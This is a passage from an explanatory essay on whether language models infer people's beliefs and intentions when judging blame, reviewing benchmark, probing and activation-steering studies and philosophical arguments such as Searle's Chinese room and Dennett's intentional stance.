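A language model could recognize that one user lied and the other made an honest mistake, yet not use that distinction to assign blame. It could blame both women equally because a patient was hurt in each case. It could also blame the liar more for a bad reason, such as the word "poison" in her story. A match between a model's verdicts and people's therefore doesn't show that the model attributes the same beliefs and motives as people do, or that those attributions produce its verdicts.

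### How often the verdicts match

In the artillery example from Yu and colleagues, a model rates how responsible the general, the platoon leader and the soldier each are for the workers' injuries and, separately, how much blame each deserves. For each rating, it chooses from "no", "low", "medium" and "high".

Many of the 7,639 questions come from stories like this one, built around eight situations such as a drowning or an allergic reaction to food. The rest come from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote the posts as short third-person stories. Two social psychologists answered every question without seeing each other's answers.

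The psychologists agreed with each other on 86.8 per cent of the original 8,800 questions, and the researchers kept only those. Grok-4.3, the best of the 32 models, matched the psychologists' answer 58 per cent of the time. The gap between the models and the psychologists is wider than the difference between these two figures, because the models were tested only on questions the psychologists agreed on. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 41 per cent on responsibility, and the average model scored 43. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

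A model can infer people's beliefs and intentions correctly and still score low. Yu and colleagues also tested a simple rule from attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. They gave the rule the correct facts about each person, including whether the person could have foreseen the harm and had a duty to prevent it. The rule matched the experts on 46.9 per cent of the blame questions, which was better than the average model (39.8 per cent) but worse than the best ones. It matched them on only 33.5 per cent of the responsibility questions. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from how a judge weighs the facts and where the judge draws the line between "medium" and "high".

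Comparing how a model and the experts rank the people in a story avoids the problem of where to draw those lines. Grok-4.3's responsibility rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the experts' in stories where nobody had to answer for anyone else, but only 0.32 in chains of command like the artillery example. Telling models to consider intention, duty and the other factors before answering helped slightly less, on average, than telling them to think step by step.

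### Telling the same story differently

A verdict based on what someone knew and wanted should stay the same when the wording changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, had one model rewrite them, and asked four others who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather or cutting a sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. That is within the range of random variation, since the models gave a different verdict on 4 to 13 per cent of dilemmas when given the same text again.

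Changing the point of view mattered much more. The researchers retold each story in the third person, and also in a plainer first-person version without the forum's jargon, and 24.3 per cent of verdicts changed. Some of these changes could be sensible, because a narrator who was in the quarrel has an interest in looking good, whereas a neutral narrator in a test story normally states the facts. But the changes were most common in dilemmas where a model already tended to contradict itself, which looks more like unstable verdicts shifting with the wording than like a consistent distrust of narrators.

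The prompt's format also affected the verdict. In a sample of 1,200 stories, two prompts that asked for a fixed verdict but arranged the instructions differently produced the same answer only 67.6 per cent of the time. The sample contained equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so it probably had more hard cases than the forum does. Even so, any single score for how well a model's judgments of blame match people's depends partly on the prompt.

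Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed details that affect people's moral decisions, for example by turning anonymous hostages into the decision-maker's family. They asked 22 models what to do, not whom to blame. Nearly all became more willing to break a moral rule, but most responded more to a reminder of the benefits than to a family tie, whereas people responded more to the family tie.

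How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether its judgments would shift as people's did when the dilemmas were changed. GPT-4o-mini matched a survey of 132 people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, and an older open model, OpenHermes-2.5, matched it on only 35 per cent. Yet for two of the three kinds of change, OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's than GPT-4o-mini's did. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so these correlations are rough.

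### The same verdict with different motives

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) examines whether people and language models that make similar moral judgments also attribute similar motives. In the study's story, a hospital doctor, Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatment that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five language models rated Dr Bauer's moral character and motives on a six-point scale.

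The models ranked Dr Bauer's character in the four versions much as people did, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 in the main comparison. The table gives the change in each average rating when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet:

| | Wish to help | Hostility | Self-interest | Sense of duty | Moral character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | +0.66 | −0.80 | +2.55 | +1.23 |
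| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 | −0.73 | +3.62 | +2.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 | −2.76 | +4.95 | +2.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 | −1.06 | +1.74 | +1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.65 | +0.26 | −0.31 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 | −3.07 | +3.93 | +2.61 |

People thought Dr Bauer had reported out of duty, and suspected some wish to hurt Dr Schmitt. They saw no more desire to help others than if Dr Bauer had kept quiet, whereas every model attributed more of that desire to Dr Bauer for reporting the fraud. Nobody can check who was right, because the story is fictional and doesn't state a motive. If a hospital asked a model whether Dr Bauer had acted well, it would get roughly the answer its staff would give. The difference could matter if the hospital then asked how far to rely on Dr Bauer's next accusation, because a model that didn't account for a possible grudge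 might overestimate Dr Bauer's reliability.

Wu and Dreher also found that people who attributed more hostility to Dr Bauer rated Dr Bauer's character lower. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, and close to zero in some.

This evidence about reasons doesn't show that the inferred motives caused the character ratings. Each model rated motives and character in a single response, so the character rating could have shaped the motive ratings as easily as the reverse. The models' ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, which can make a link look weaker than it is. High correlations across only four versions of a story can mislead too. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation was 0.92, although the model gave Dr Bauer almost the same character rating for keeping quiet as for going to the newspaper.

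### Facts that a model has but doesn't use

A model may correctly infer what someone believes and still not use that belief when judging what they did. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

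These are the percentages some of the models got right, including newer models the researchers added in a later version. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

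A score of 15 per cent is too low to be guesswork. GPT-4o consistently judged Mary's behaviour unreasonable, apparently because it had read about the mould, even though it correctly answered that she hadn't noticed any. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. In another story, a woman hides a venomous snake in her toolbox and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control.

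Reminding a model of its answer about what the person knew had a much bigger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the last question rose from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent, so it could use that answer when reminded of it. GPT-4o reached only 42.2 per cent. The word "reasonable" may be part of the problem, because it could mean "sensible given the mould" as well as "sensible given what Mary knew". However, people answered the three questions more consistently, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

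A more recent study found that models do take knowledge into account when the story spells it out. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories in which two patients need the same kidney. One of them, patient B, has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. The researchers varied what B knew about the danger:

- B knew that the habit could cause kidney failure.
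- B didn't know, but could easily have found out, and most people in B's community knew.
- B didn't know and couldn't easily have found out, and most people in the community didn't know either.

People's ratings of B's responsibility and fault hardly differed between these cases, but the models' ratings were much lower in the last case. Models also excused B when someone had wrongly assured B that the habit was safe, and it made little difference whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI agent.

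The details suggest that the models were responding mainly to whether B could have known, not to what B knew, so this may not be the missing link between belief and blame. Their ratings barely changed between the first and second cases, even though B's knowledge differs between them, but changed a lot between the second and third, where B is equally ignorant. Whether B could have known is a sensible thing to consider for an unintended harm, and in the path model of blame it is part of the agent's capacity to prevent the harm. The models arguably responded to the right facts better than the people did. But they could have done so by using a sentence about access to information, without representing B's mind at all.

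### Responsible but not at fault

The kidney stories also show that models can judge responsibility much as people do but act on that judgment differently. On a five-point scale, the models rated patient B's responsibility for the harmful habit at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. But when Hosseini and colleagues asked who should get the kidney, 67.6 per cent of people chose the patient without the habit. Models using extended reasoning did so 9.4 per cent of the time, and other models 24.7 per cent. In most of their other answers, the models chose to decide at random.

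The models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale), and were less willing to agree that not getting the kidney was B's own fault. That doesn't necessarily mean they avoid blaming people, since anyone who thinks hospitals shouldn't ration kidneys by past behaviour could consistently hold that B is responsible for drinking but not at fault for being refused. In most of the written reasoning the researchers examined, models that had rated B highly responsible acknowledged this but set it aside for the sake of fairness. Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produced an answer, but here it fits the ratings.

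The models applied a principle of equal treatment that some medical ethicists share, rather than simply failing to connect a verdict with its consequences. Hosseini and colleagues point out the practical risk that a doctor who sees a model agree about responsibility will expect it to agree about treatment too. The same could happen to a manager who asks a model who caused an accident and then whether to dismiss that person.

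### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Comparing answers can't establish whether a belief or intention that a model has inferred produces its verdict. Yu and colleagues therefore looked inside five open models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). That makes them tiny by current standards. The researchers searched for five properties of the person being judged:

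- **Intention:** the person performed the action deliberately.
- **Voluntariness:** the person acted freely, without orders or pressure.
- **Foreknowledge:** the person knew that the harm could follow, or should have foreseen it.
- **Controllability:** the person was practically able to prevent the harm.
- **Obligation:** the person had a duty to prevent it.

For each property, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the model's internal activity. They recorded this activity after the model had finished reasoning, just before it gave its verdict. The probes for intention and obligation were right almost 90 per cent of the time in the three largest models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probes for foreknowledge were less accurate. For the constructed stories, the researchers tested each probe on a kind of situation that was missing from its training,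 so it couldn't succeed by recognising, say, the drowning story. In the three largest models, the probes were also mostly more accurate than a classifier trained only on the wording of the story.

A property that a probe can read from the model's activity may still have no effect on the verdict. To test this, the researchers used each probe to find the direction in the activity for "more intention", or more of another property, and removed the part it shared with the other probes. Then they pushed the activity along that direction, or the opposite one, and let the model finish its answer. According to attribution theory, adding any of the five properties should raise responsibility and blame, and removing it should lower them.

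A test passed only if more than half of the verdicts moved the right way. The researchers compared each result with the model's original answer, with a push of the same size in a random direction, and with a push based on a probe trained on scrambled labels. Five models, five properties and two kinds of verdict made 50 tests at each depth. At 60 per cent of the way through the layers, 33 of the 50 passed, compared with six at 20 per cent and nine at the final layer.

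Intention and obligation passed the test in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60 and 80 per cent depth. Controllability passed only at isolated layers. Foreknowledge affected verdicts of both responsibility and blame in the two Llama models, but only verdicts of responsibility in the two Qwen models. A verdict that stayed the same counted as a failure, so a failed test doesn't prove that a model ignores a property.

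These are the most direct results so far on what influences a language model's verdicts. They are weaker evidence about beliefs and intentions than the names of the properties suggest, because none of the five probes isolates what a person believed, and "intention" here means only that the action was deliberate. Grace deliberately puts powder in her co-worker's coffee whether she thinks it is sugar or poison, so the intention probe should give the same reading in both cases. The difference between accident and murder falls under foreknowledge, which had less consistent effects. Foreknowledge also combines what people knew with what they should have known, so a nurse who read the notice about the swapped bottles and one who should have read it but didn't would get the same label.

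The pushes may also have succeeded because the probe, which reads the model just before its verdict, partly detects the verdict itself. This could happen if people who act deliberately and have a duty usually get higher ratings. Pushing along the probe's direction would then raise the rating without involving intention. The random and scrambled directions don't rule this out, since neither would carry information about the verdict.

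Yu and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning. The probes identified the properties slightly more accurately there, averaging 73.8 per cent compared with 71.1 per cent just before the verdict. So the models had the information early, and the probes weren't only detecting a finished answer. But pushes at that point had less consistent effects, mostly in the Llama models.

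The results from the two smallest models are another reason for caution. These models' rankings of the people in a story had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.09 or less on average), yet intention and obligation passed the tests in both. Evidently, a property can shift a model's verdict in the right direction even when the model judges blame poorly.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) raises a similar problem for research on moral judgment in general. When a model completes a sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a component that changes the answer may be responding to the moral content, to any judgment of conduct (including etiquette), or only to the word "morally". The study compares 14 open models on moral sentences and on sentences that judge conduct but that readers rated as hardly moral. Research on blame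 needs similar comparisons. For example, if the "obligation" direction also raised a model's rating of how badly a storm had damaged a house, it would probably represent severity instead of duty.

### When the harm changes the intention

Even if judgments of intention and blame are linked, blame might influence judgments of intention, rather than the reverse. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad than if it is good, even when the agent cares equally little about it. In one story based on his work, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and doesn't care. In other stories, the side effect is good, and the agent also foresees it and doesn't care.

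Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave three open models 80 stories of this kind and had them rate how intentional each side effect was, from 0 to 10. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. These are the average differences between bad and good side effects:

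| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |

A study of 22 people found a difference of 3.15. In a larger version of Gemma, fine-tuning raised the difference to 6.07, about twice the human figure.

The researchers then ran each story through both versions of a model and, at one layer, replaced the fine-tuned version's activity with the original's. At the layer where this worked best, the difference fell to zero in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma, while scores on general tests stayed roughly the same. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a small set of layers, but this may be too strong, because the activity at one layer carries the results of all the earlier ones. The patched model in effect used the original version up to that layer and the fine-tuned version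 after it. The experiment does show that the bias depends on something fine-tuning changed in the earlier part of the model.

This matters for any system in which a language model estimates a person's intentions and a formula calculates the blame. If the harm has already raised the model's estimate of how intentional the act was, a formula that also adds blame for the harm would count it twice. It also complicates the results from Yu and colleagues, because all their stories end badly and so can't be used to tell how much a bad outcome alone affects what a model infers about the person.

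### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would change only the belief a model attributes to someone and measure how the model's judgment of blame changes. It would also need to include some situations where that belief excuses the person and others where it incriminates them. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an internal direction that simply increases blame for one that represents the belief.

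Suppose one patient needs penicillin and is allergic to aspirin, and another needs aspirin and is allergic to penicillin. A nurse who knows this gives one of them a tablet from a bottle that a pharmacist has filled with the wrong drug, and the patient falls ill. The versions of this case differ only in which patient gets the tablet and what the nurse thinks it is. If she thinks it is penicillin, giving it to the first patient is an innocent mistake, but giving it to the second is a terrible act. If she thinks it is aspirin, the verdicts should be reversed.

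The researchers would first check that the model's verdicts follow this pattern, using several wordings and points of view to allow for the instability that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found. They would ask for the verdict without first asking what the nurse believed, because SimpleToM showed how much such a reminder can help.

Next they would find where the model represents the nurse's belief, using the method that revealed how some models track what each character thinks is in a cup. They would copy that part of the activity from a run in which she thinks the tablet is penicillin into one in which she thinks it is aspirin. If the belief drives the verdict, blame should fall for the first patient and rise for the second. The model's answer about what the bottle really contains and its verdict on the pharmacist should stay the same.

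In an equally important reverse test, the researchers would change the belief in the story but hold the model's internal record of it at the old value. If the verdict still changed, the model would be reaching it in some other way, perhaps through an association between the words "allergic" and "penicillin" that doesn't involve the nurse.

Models that reason at length before answering may write the belief down and use it later, so changing their internal activity early on could have no effect. This might explain some of the patchy results Yu and colleagues got when they changed the activity at the end of the prompt. For these models, researchers would also have to edit the written reasoning, for example by replacing "she thought it was aspirin" with "she thought it was penicillin" and letting the model continue from there.

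Anyone with access to a frontier model can run the part of this experiment that only changes the story. Copying internal activity requires the model's weights. Companies keep the weights of the strongest models private, so the developers would have to run that part themselves or give outside researchers access.

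## The view that calculating about minds is not understanding them

Suppose a language model passed that test, so that changing its record of what the nurse believed changed its verdict on her in the right way. Some philosophers would still say it had only simulated a judgment, because they think computation alone can't amount to understanding, however well it fits the facts. But "simulate" has several meanings, and an objection to one kind of simulation may not apply to another.

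A machine can simulate a judge by imitating a judge's answers. The usual objection is that the right answers can come from a process that has nothing to do with minds, such as looking them up in a stored table. This objection applies to particular methods, and researchers can answer it with experiments like those on language models' shortcuts.

A machine can also simulate the person it is judging, as a weather program simulates a storm. Baker and colleagues' model does this when it calculates what a student with certain beliefs and desires would do. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle points out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything.

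This is a good reason to deny that the simulated student really wants lunch. But a model of the student can be right about him without wanting anything itself, just as a computer can forecast rain correctly without getting wet. Searle doesn't object to using computers this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* uses the term "weak AI" for the view that simulation is useful for studying minds, as it is for studying the weather. To show that a machine doesn't understand the people it models, Searle needs a different argument, about whether the machine grasps its own conclusions.

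Simulation theorists use the word "simulation" to describe how people use their own minds as a model of someone else's. The objection is that a machine may have no suitable mind to use, because it has never felt pain or fear.

### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank and others at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give similar answers by using a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such programs understood the stories.

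Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story and some questions, and the symbols he passes back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running these rules as a program does only what he does, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

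The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a later version in premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols according to their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Operating on symbols according to their shape is not enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

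The room is meant to support the third premise.

The argument applies to judgments of blame if we replace the restaurant story with the one about Grace. Searle follows the rules and passes out symbols that mean "She is not to blame, because she believed the powder was sugar." He has used the Chinese word for "believed" correctly, and could do so for thousands of other stories, but he doesn't know that the story has a person in it. He knows what a belief is and presumably has views about poisoning, but he used neither that knowledge nor those views to produce the answer. If he is right about computers, a machine could attribute the correct belief to everyone it judged without understanding what a belief is.

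This conclusion doesn't depend on the machine using a shortcut. Searle could carry out inverse planning by hand, or follow the steps researchers have found inside language models, and he would understand the story no better. But the argument doesn't show that the verdict on Grace is wrong. Searle also accepts that some machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine. He claims that a brain thinks because of its physical and biological powers, and that a program alone can't supply them.

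### Whether the whole system understands

A common response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, he argues, but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

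Searle's critics think he is looking for understanding in the wrong place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by David Cole, who imagines asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't describe Searle, so if anyone understands the questions, it is someone else. Similarly, the room might excuse Grace in Chinese while Searle, asked in English, says that anyone handling powders in a chemical factory should check them first. The Chinese verdict isn't his, so his failure to understand it doesn't show that nothing understands it.

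Searle replies that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding. He is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the room understands anything. But he set out to prove that the room doesn't understand, and the reply casts serious doubt on that proof.

The philosopher David Chalmers uses a parody to argue that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Recipes are purely formal, and form isn't enough to make anything crumbly, yet following a recipe can produce a crumbly cake. A running program is likewise a physical process with effects of its own, so it may have properties that a written program lacks.

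According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means, but it could learn if it had a camera, arms and a way of moving around. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He could process them, and send out others that moved the robot's arms, without knowing where the first came from or what the others did. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols inside a robot is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that its failure doesn't show that every link would fail.

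Pepper, the robot that learned whose tips to follow, had a link of this kind, because its symbols for the two places on the table depended on what its camera detected. The word "believes" is harder to connect to the world, because a camera cannot detect a belief directly.

Other theories, on which a symbol gets its meaning from its connections to other states of the same system, may suit "believes" better. In the encyclopedia's example, a computer's state might represent a kiwi because it is connected to the states for "bird" and "flightless". Similarly, a state would represent belief if it had the right connections to the states for seeing, wanting and acting. Inverse-planning models have such connections by design.

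If understanding consists of several abilities, language models may have only some of them. GPT-4o correctly answered that Mary didn't know about the mould in her can of Pringles, then called her unreasonable for buying the can. This would be evidence that it partially grasps belief. Searle would reject this theory of understanding because he ties meaning to states that are at least potentially conscious. He says that computers have no understanding, not even a partial one.

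### Where the meaning comes from

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about Paris, and so can a book, but many philosophers think the book is about Paris only because people wrote it and read it that way. They say the belief has original (or intrinsic) intentionality and the book has derived intentionality.

*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) illustrates the distinction with an American vending machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state that "means" it has received one. If its owners move it to Panama, the same state occurs when someone inserts a quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size, weight and material. American quarters now count as fakes. The mechanism is unchanged, so what the state means, and what counts as a mistake, must depend on the people who use the machine.

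The calculation about the nurse and the two bottles can be relabeled in the same way. A mechanic could replace "means to help" with "the pump is sound", "knows of the swap" with "the valve is open", and "takes this bottle" with "the warning light comes on". With the same numbers, the program would give a probability of 0.984 that the pump was sound and the valve closed. The program is about a nurse only because an investigator uses it that way. This doesn't weaken the investigator's conclusion about her, but it is hard to say that the program itself understands anything about nurses.

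A language model is a less clear case, because nobody labelled its internal states. It developed them by learning from human writing, and it would be very difficult to find another subject that fitted all the relations between the words in that writing. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a state gets its content partly from its history, including learning. He compared the states of machines built by people to counterfeit money, which can look perfect but has the wrong origin. The encyclopedia suggests that his theory could still allow a machine that learns to have real beliefs. It is an open question whether reading about people is the right kind of history for understanding them.

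Daniel Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality. In his view, we attribute beliefs to animals, other people and even ourselves because doing so helps us predict behaviour, and there is no further fact about whose mental states really have meaning. If he is right, having only derived intentionality can't count against machines, because people have only that kind too.

### Why successful prediction might be enough

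Much of the opposition to Searle is based on functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whether it is made of wood or rubber. By the same reasoning, a machine has a belief about Grace's belief if it has a state that does the same job as such a belief does in a person. The state would have to change with evidence about what Grace saw, combine with information about what she wanted, and help to predict what she would do. A functionalist can agree that the machine is only calculating and add that people's brains calculate too.

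Dennett's version starts from what he calls the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his instructions for adopting it. You treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. Then you work out what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Inverse planning uses the same reasoning in reverse, inferring beliefs and desires from actions.

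The intentional stance works on a wide range of things. Dennett (1976), in *Conditions of Personhood*, says it is the only good way to play against a strong chess computer. It even works a little on an apple tree, which will blossom in late autumn if someone "tricks" it into "thinking" it is spring by lighting a small fire underneath. Anything whose behaviour we can successfully predict this way is an intentional system. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes Dennett as saying that success is a practical matter, whatever the thing "really" believes, but objects to treating beliefs as mere instruments of prediction.

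Searle similarly objects to the claim that even a thermostat has beliefs. He thinks a theory of mind has to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats, and a theory that gives thermostats beliefs puts minds everywhere. Dennett accepts that a tree is an intentional system, though a negligible one, but he doesn't think this makes it a person, because a person must also be able to take the intentional stance towards others.

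Dennett calls something that treats others as having beliefs and desires a second-order intentional system, because we have to attribute to it beliefs or desires about beliefs or desires. On this view, a system has a theory of mind if it succeeds by treating others as believers. Its successes have to include some that we can explain only by supposing that it attributes beliefs to others, because Dennett also holds that we should attribute the simplest states that account for the behaviour. For example, when a dog begs for supper, we can suppose that it wants food and expects begging to produce some, without adding that it wants its owner to believe it is hungry.

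Dennett's best example is another dog, which wanted the chair its owner was sitting in. It scratched at the front door as if it wanted to go out, and when the owner got up to open the door, it ran back and took the chair. This looks like an attempt to give the owner a false belief. But if the dog often scratched to be let out, it may have learned only that scratching makes its owner stand up. Dennett would be more impressed by a new trick, such as running to the window and growling at nothing.

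By this standard, Pepper doesn't have a theory of mind, because we can explain where it looks without attributing any beliefs about beliefs to it. GPT-5 has a better claim to one, because it could give characters false beliefs in Slater and colleagues' tasks, often in combinations it was unlikely to have practised. It might have relied on a rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which doesn't mention beliefs. But GPT-5 could also often achieve goals about what one character thinks another believes, which that rule alone wouldn't handle.

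But predicting what people do isn't always enough for judging blame. The nurse would take the same bottle whether she was making an honest mistake or knowingly causing harm. Dennett could answer that the two explanations predict different behaviour in other situations, for example if someone tells her about the swap before she gives the drug. That seems right, but then a machine has to succeed in cases where the possible explanations predict different behaviour, and its overall success rate might not show whether it does.

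Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, builds on Dennett and sets three conditions that an AI system must meet to be a person: agency, theory of mind and self-awareness. A system has theory of mind to the extent that it has higher-order states, such as beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and a person must also be able to use this ability to communicate. This link between theory of mind and communication comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker who means something has a third-order intention, because the speaker intends the listener to recognise what response the speaker intends.

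Ward found the results of theory-of-mind tests on language models mixed. Ward uses the intentional stance to decide whether a system has mental states, so anyone who agrees with Searle will reject the evidence from such tests, however good the scores become. Under Ward's conditions, a person must have theory of mind, but a machine could read minds well enough to judge people without being a person.

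### Judging responsibility and bearing it

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses Searle's ideas to argue that language models can't be morally responsible. In Keshet's view, only an agent that can commit itself to its actions can be responsible for them. Such commitment requires original intentionality and the ability to regard actions as one's own, which together make up the kind of free will that responsibility needs. Keshet argues that language models have neither.

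Even if every step of the argument is correct, it doesn't follow that a model can't judge whether someone else is responsible. That conclusion needs the further premise that judging also requires commitment. Keshet seems to accept something like this premise, because the paper ends by denying that models bear either moral judgment or responsibility. Keshet also points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

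The further premise is plausible if judging someone means taking responsibility for a verdict, but it looks false if judging means working out correctly whether Grace is to blame. A seven-year-old can see that Grace's mistake excuses her, though no one would hold the child fully responsible for a poisoning. Keshet's own example of derived intentionality is a thermometer, whose readings people sensibly trust even though it doesn't understand temperature.

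The contradictions about promises are a problem for a judge, but a judge can be consistent without being committed to anything. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula always gives the same verdict on the same inputs, and nobody would call it committed.

The claim that models lack original intentionality matters more for judging, because if it is true, a model has no beliefs of its own about Grace or anyone else. Keshet supports it partly by pointing out that models learn to predict the next word in a text and produce answers by sampling, which means selecting each word at random according to calculated probabilities. Keshet is right that random selection isn't choice. But a developer can make a model always select the most probable word, and the dispute about whether it understands Grace would be the same.

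The description of training is also incomplete. Developers later train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers they generate themselves. And *Understanding Large Language Models* argues that a simple training goal doesn't imply simple processing. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

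Keshet answers functionalists by saying that a system can match people's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists also care about how a system gets from inputs to outputs, as the philosopher Georges Rey argued against Searle. Keshet's argument therefore gives people who already accept Searle's view a reason not to hold language models responsible, but it gives functionalists little reason to deny that a model could understand what Grace believed.

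### Judging fear without having felt it

A different doubt comes from simulation theory, the idea that people understand another person's fear by drawing on their own. If that is right, a machine that has never been afraid has to rely on general knowledge of what frightens people and how they then behave. (Whether any machine has feelings is disputed.) Theory-theorists think people rely on the same sort of knowledge, and if they are right, the machine is at no special disadvantage.

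Even if simulation theory is right, many attributions don't require feelings. A machine that makes decisions could use its own decision-making to predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate. Ward cites evidence that language models can predict their own behaviour by simulating it, so they may be able to use themselves as models, at least in this sense. A lack of feeling shouldn't prevent a machine from working out what Grace believed about the powder, or whether the pharmacist expected the nurse to read the notice.

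Feelings matter more when blame depends on what someone could reasonably have done. Suppose a man sees a child at the window of a burning house and stays outside. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, his blame depends on the cost of going in. To set that cost, a judge needs some idea of how terrified he was and whether he could have overcome his fear. Judging someone who acts in severe pain or under threat requires the same kind of understanding. So does judging cruelty, which depends on how much the victim suffered and whether the person responsible realised it.

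A person's own feelings can mislead them about what someone else feels. A firefighter who has entered dozens of burning houses may underestimate another person's terror in one. People also have to judge others whose experiences they have never shared. A juror who has never been a hostage can learn a good deal from the accounts of people who have, and a language model has learned from far more of these accounts than any juror could read.

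Second-hand knowledge is likely to be weakest where nobody has described a similar case. The stories about popcorn in a transparent bag provide some evidence of this. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that Pi and others traced many of the models' mistakes to a poor grasp of the physical situation. The chapter connects this with how models learn about the world, which is through language, without ever having seen such a bag. When the researchers spelled out what transparency implied, many of the mistakes disappeared.

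A lack of fear might have similar effects. A model could judge people well in fires and robberies, which writers have often described, but badly in stranger situations until someone explained what the person felt. Researchers could test this by giving the model equally unusual stories, some in which the right verdict depends on a feeling and others in which it depends on a belief. If the model did much worse on the stories about feelings, and describing the feeling removed the difference, that would support the argument from simulation theory. If it did equally badly on both, the more likely cause would be that the stories were unfamiliar.

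## The view that trusting and blaming need a being with something at stake

Suppose a hospital has a machine that judges its staff correctly, for the right reasons, and understands minds as well as anyone could ask. It concludes that one nurse can safely hold the keys to the drug cupboard, and gives her the keys. It concludes that another nurse injured a patient through carelessness and deserves blame. Some philosophers would still deny that the machine trusts the first nurse or blames the second. If the first nurse steals the drugs, the machine loses nothing it cares about, and the patient's injury doesn't trouble it either. Their argument can take this form:

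1. To trust someone is to be open to betrayal by them, and to blame someone is to hold a wrong against them.
2. Only a being to whom something matters can suffer betrayal or hold a wrong against anyone.
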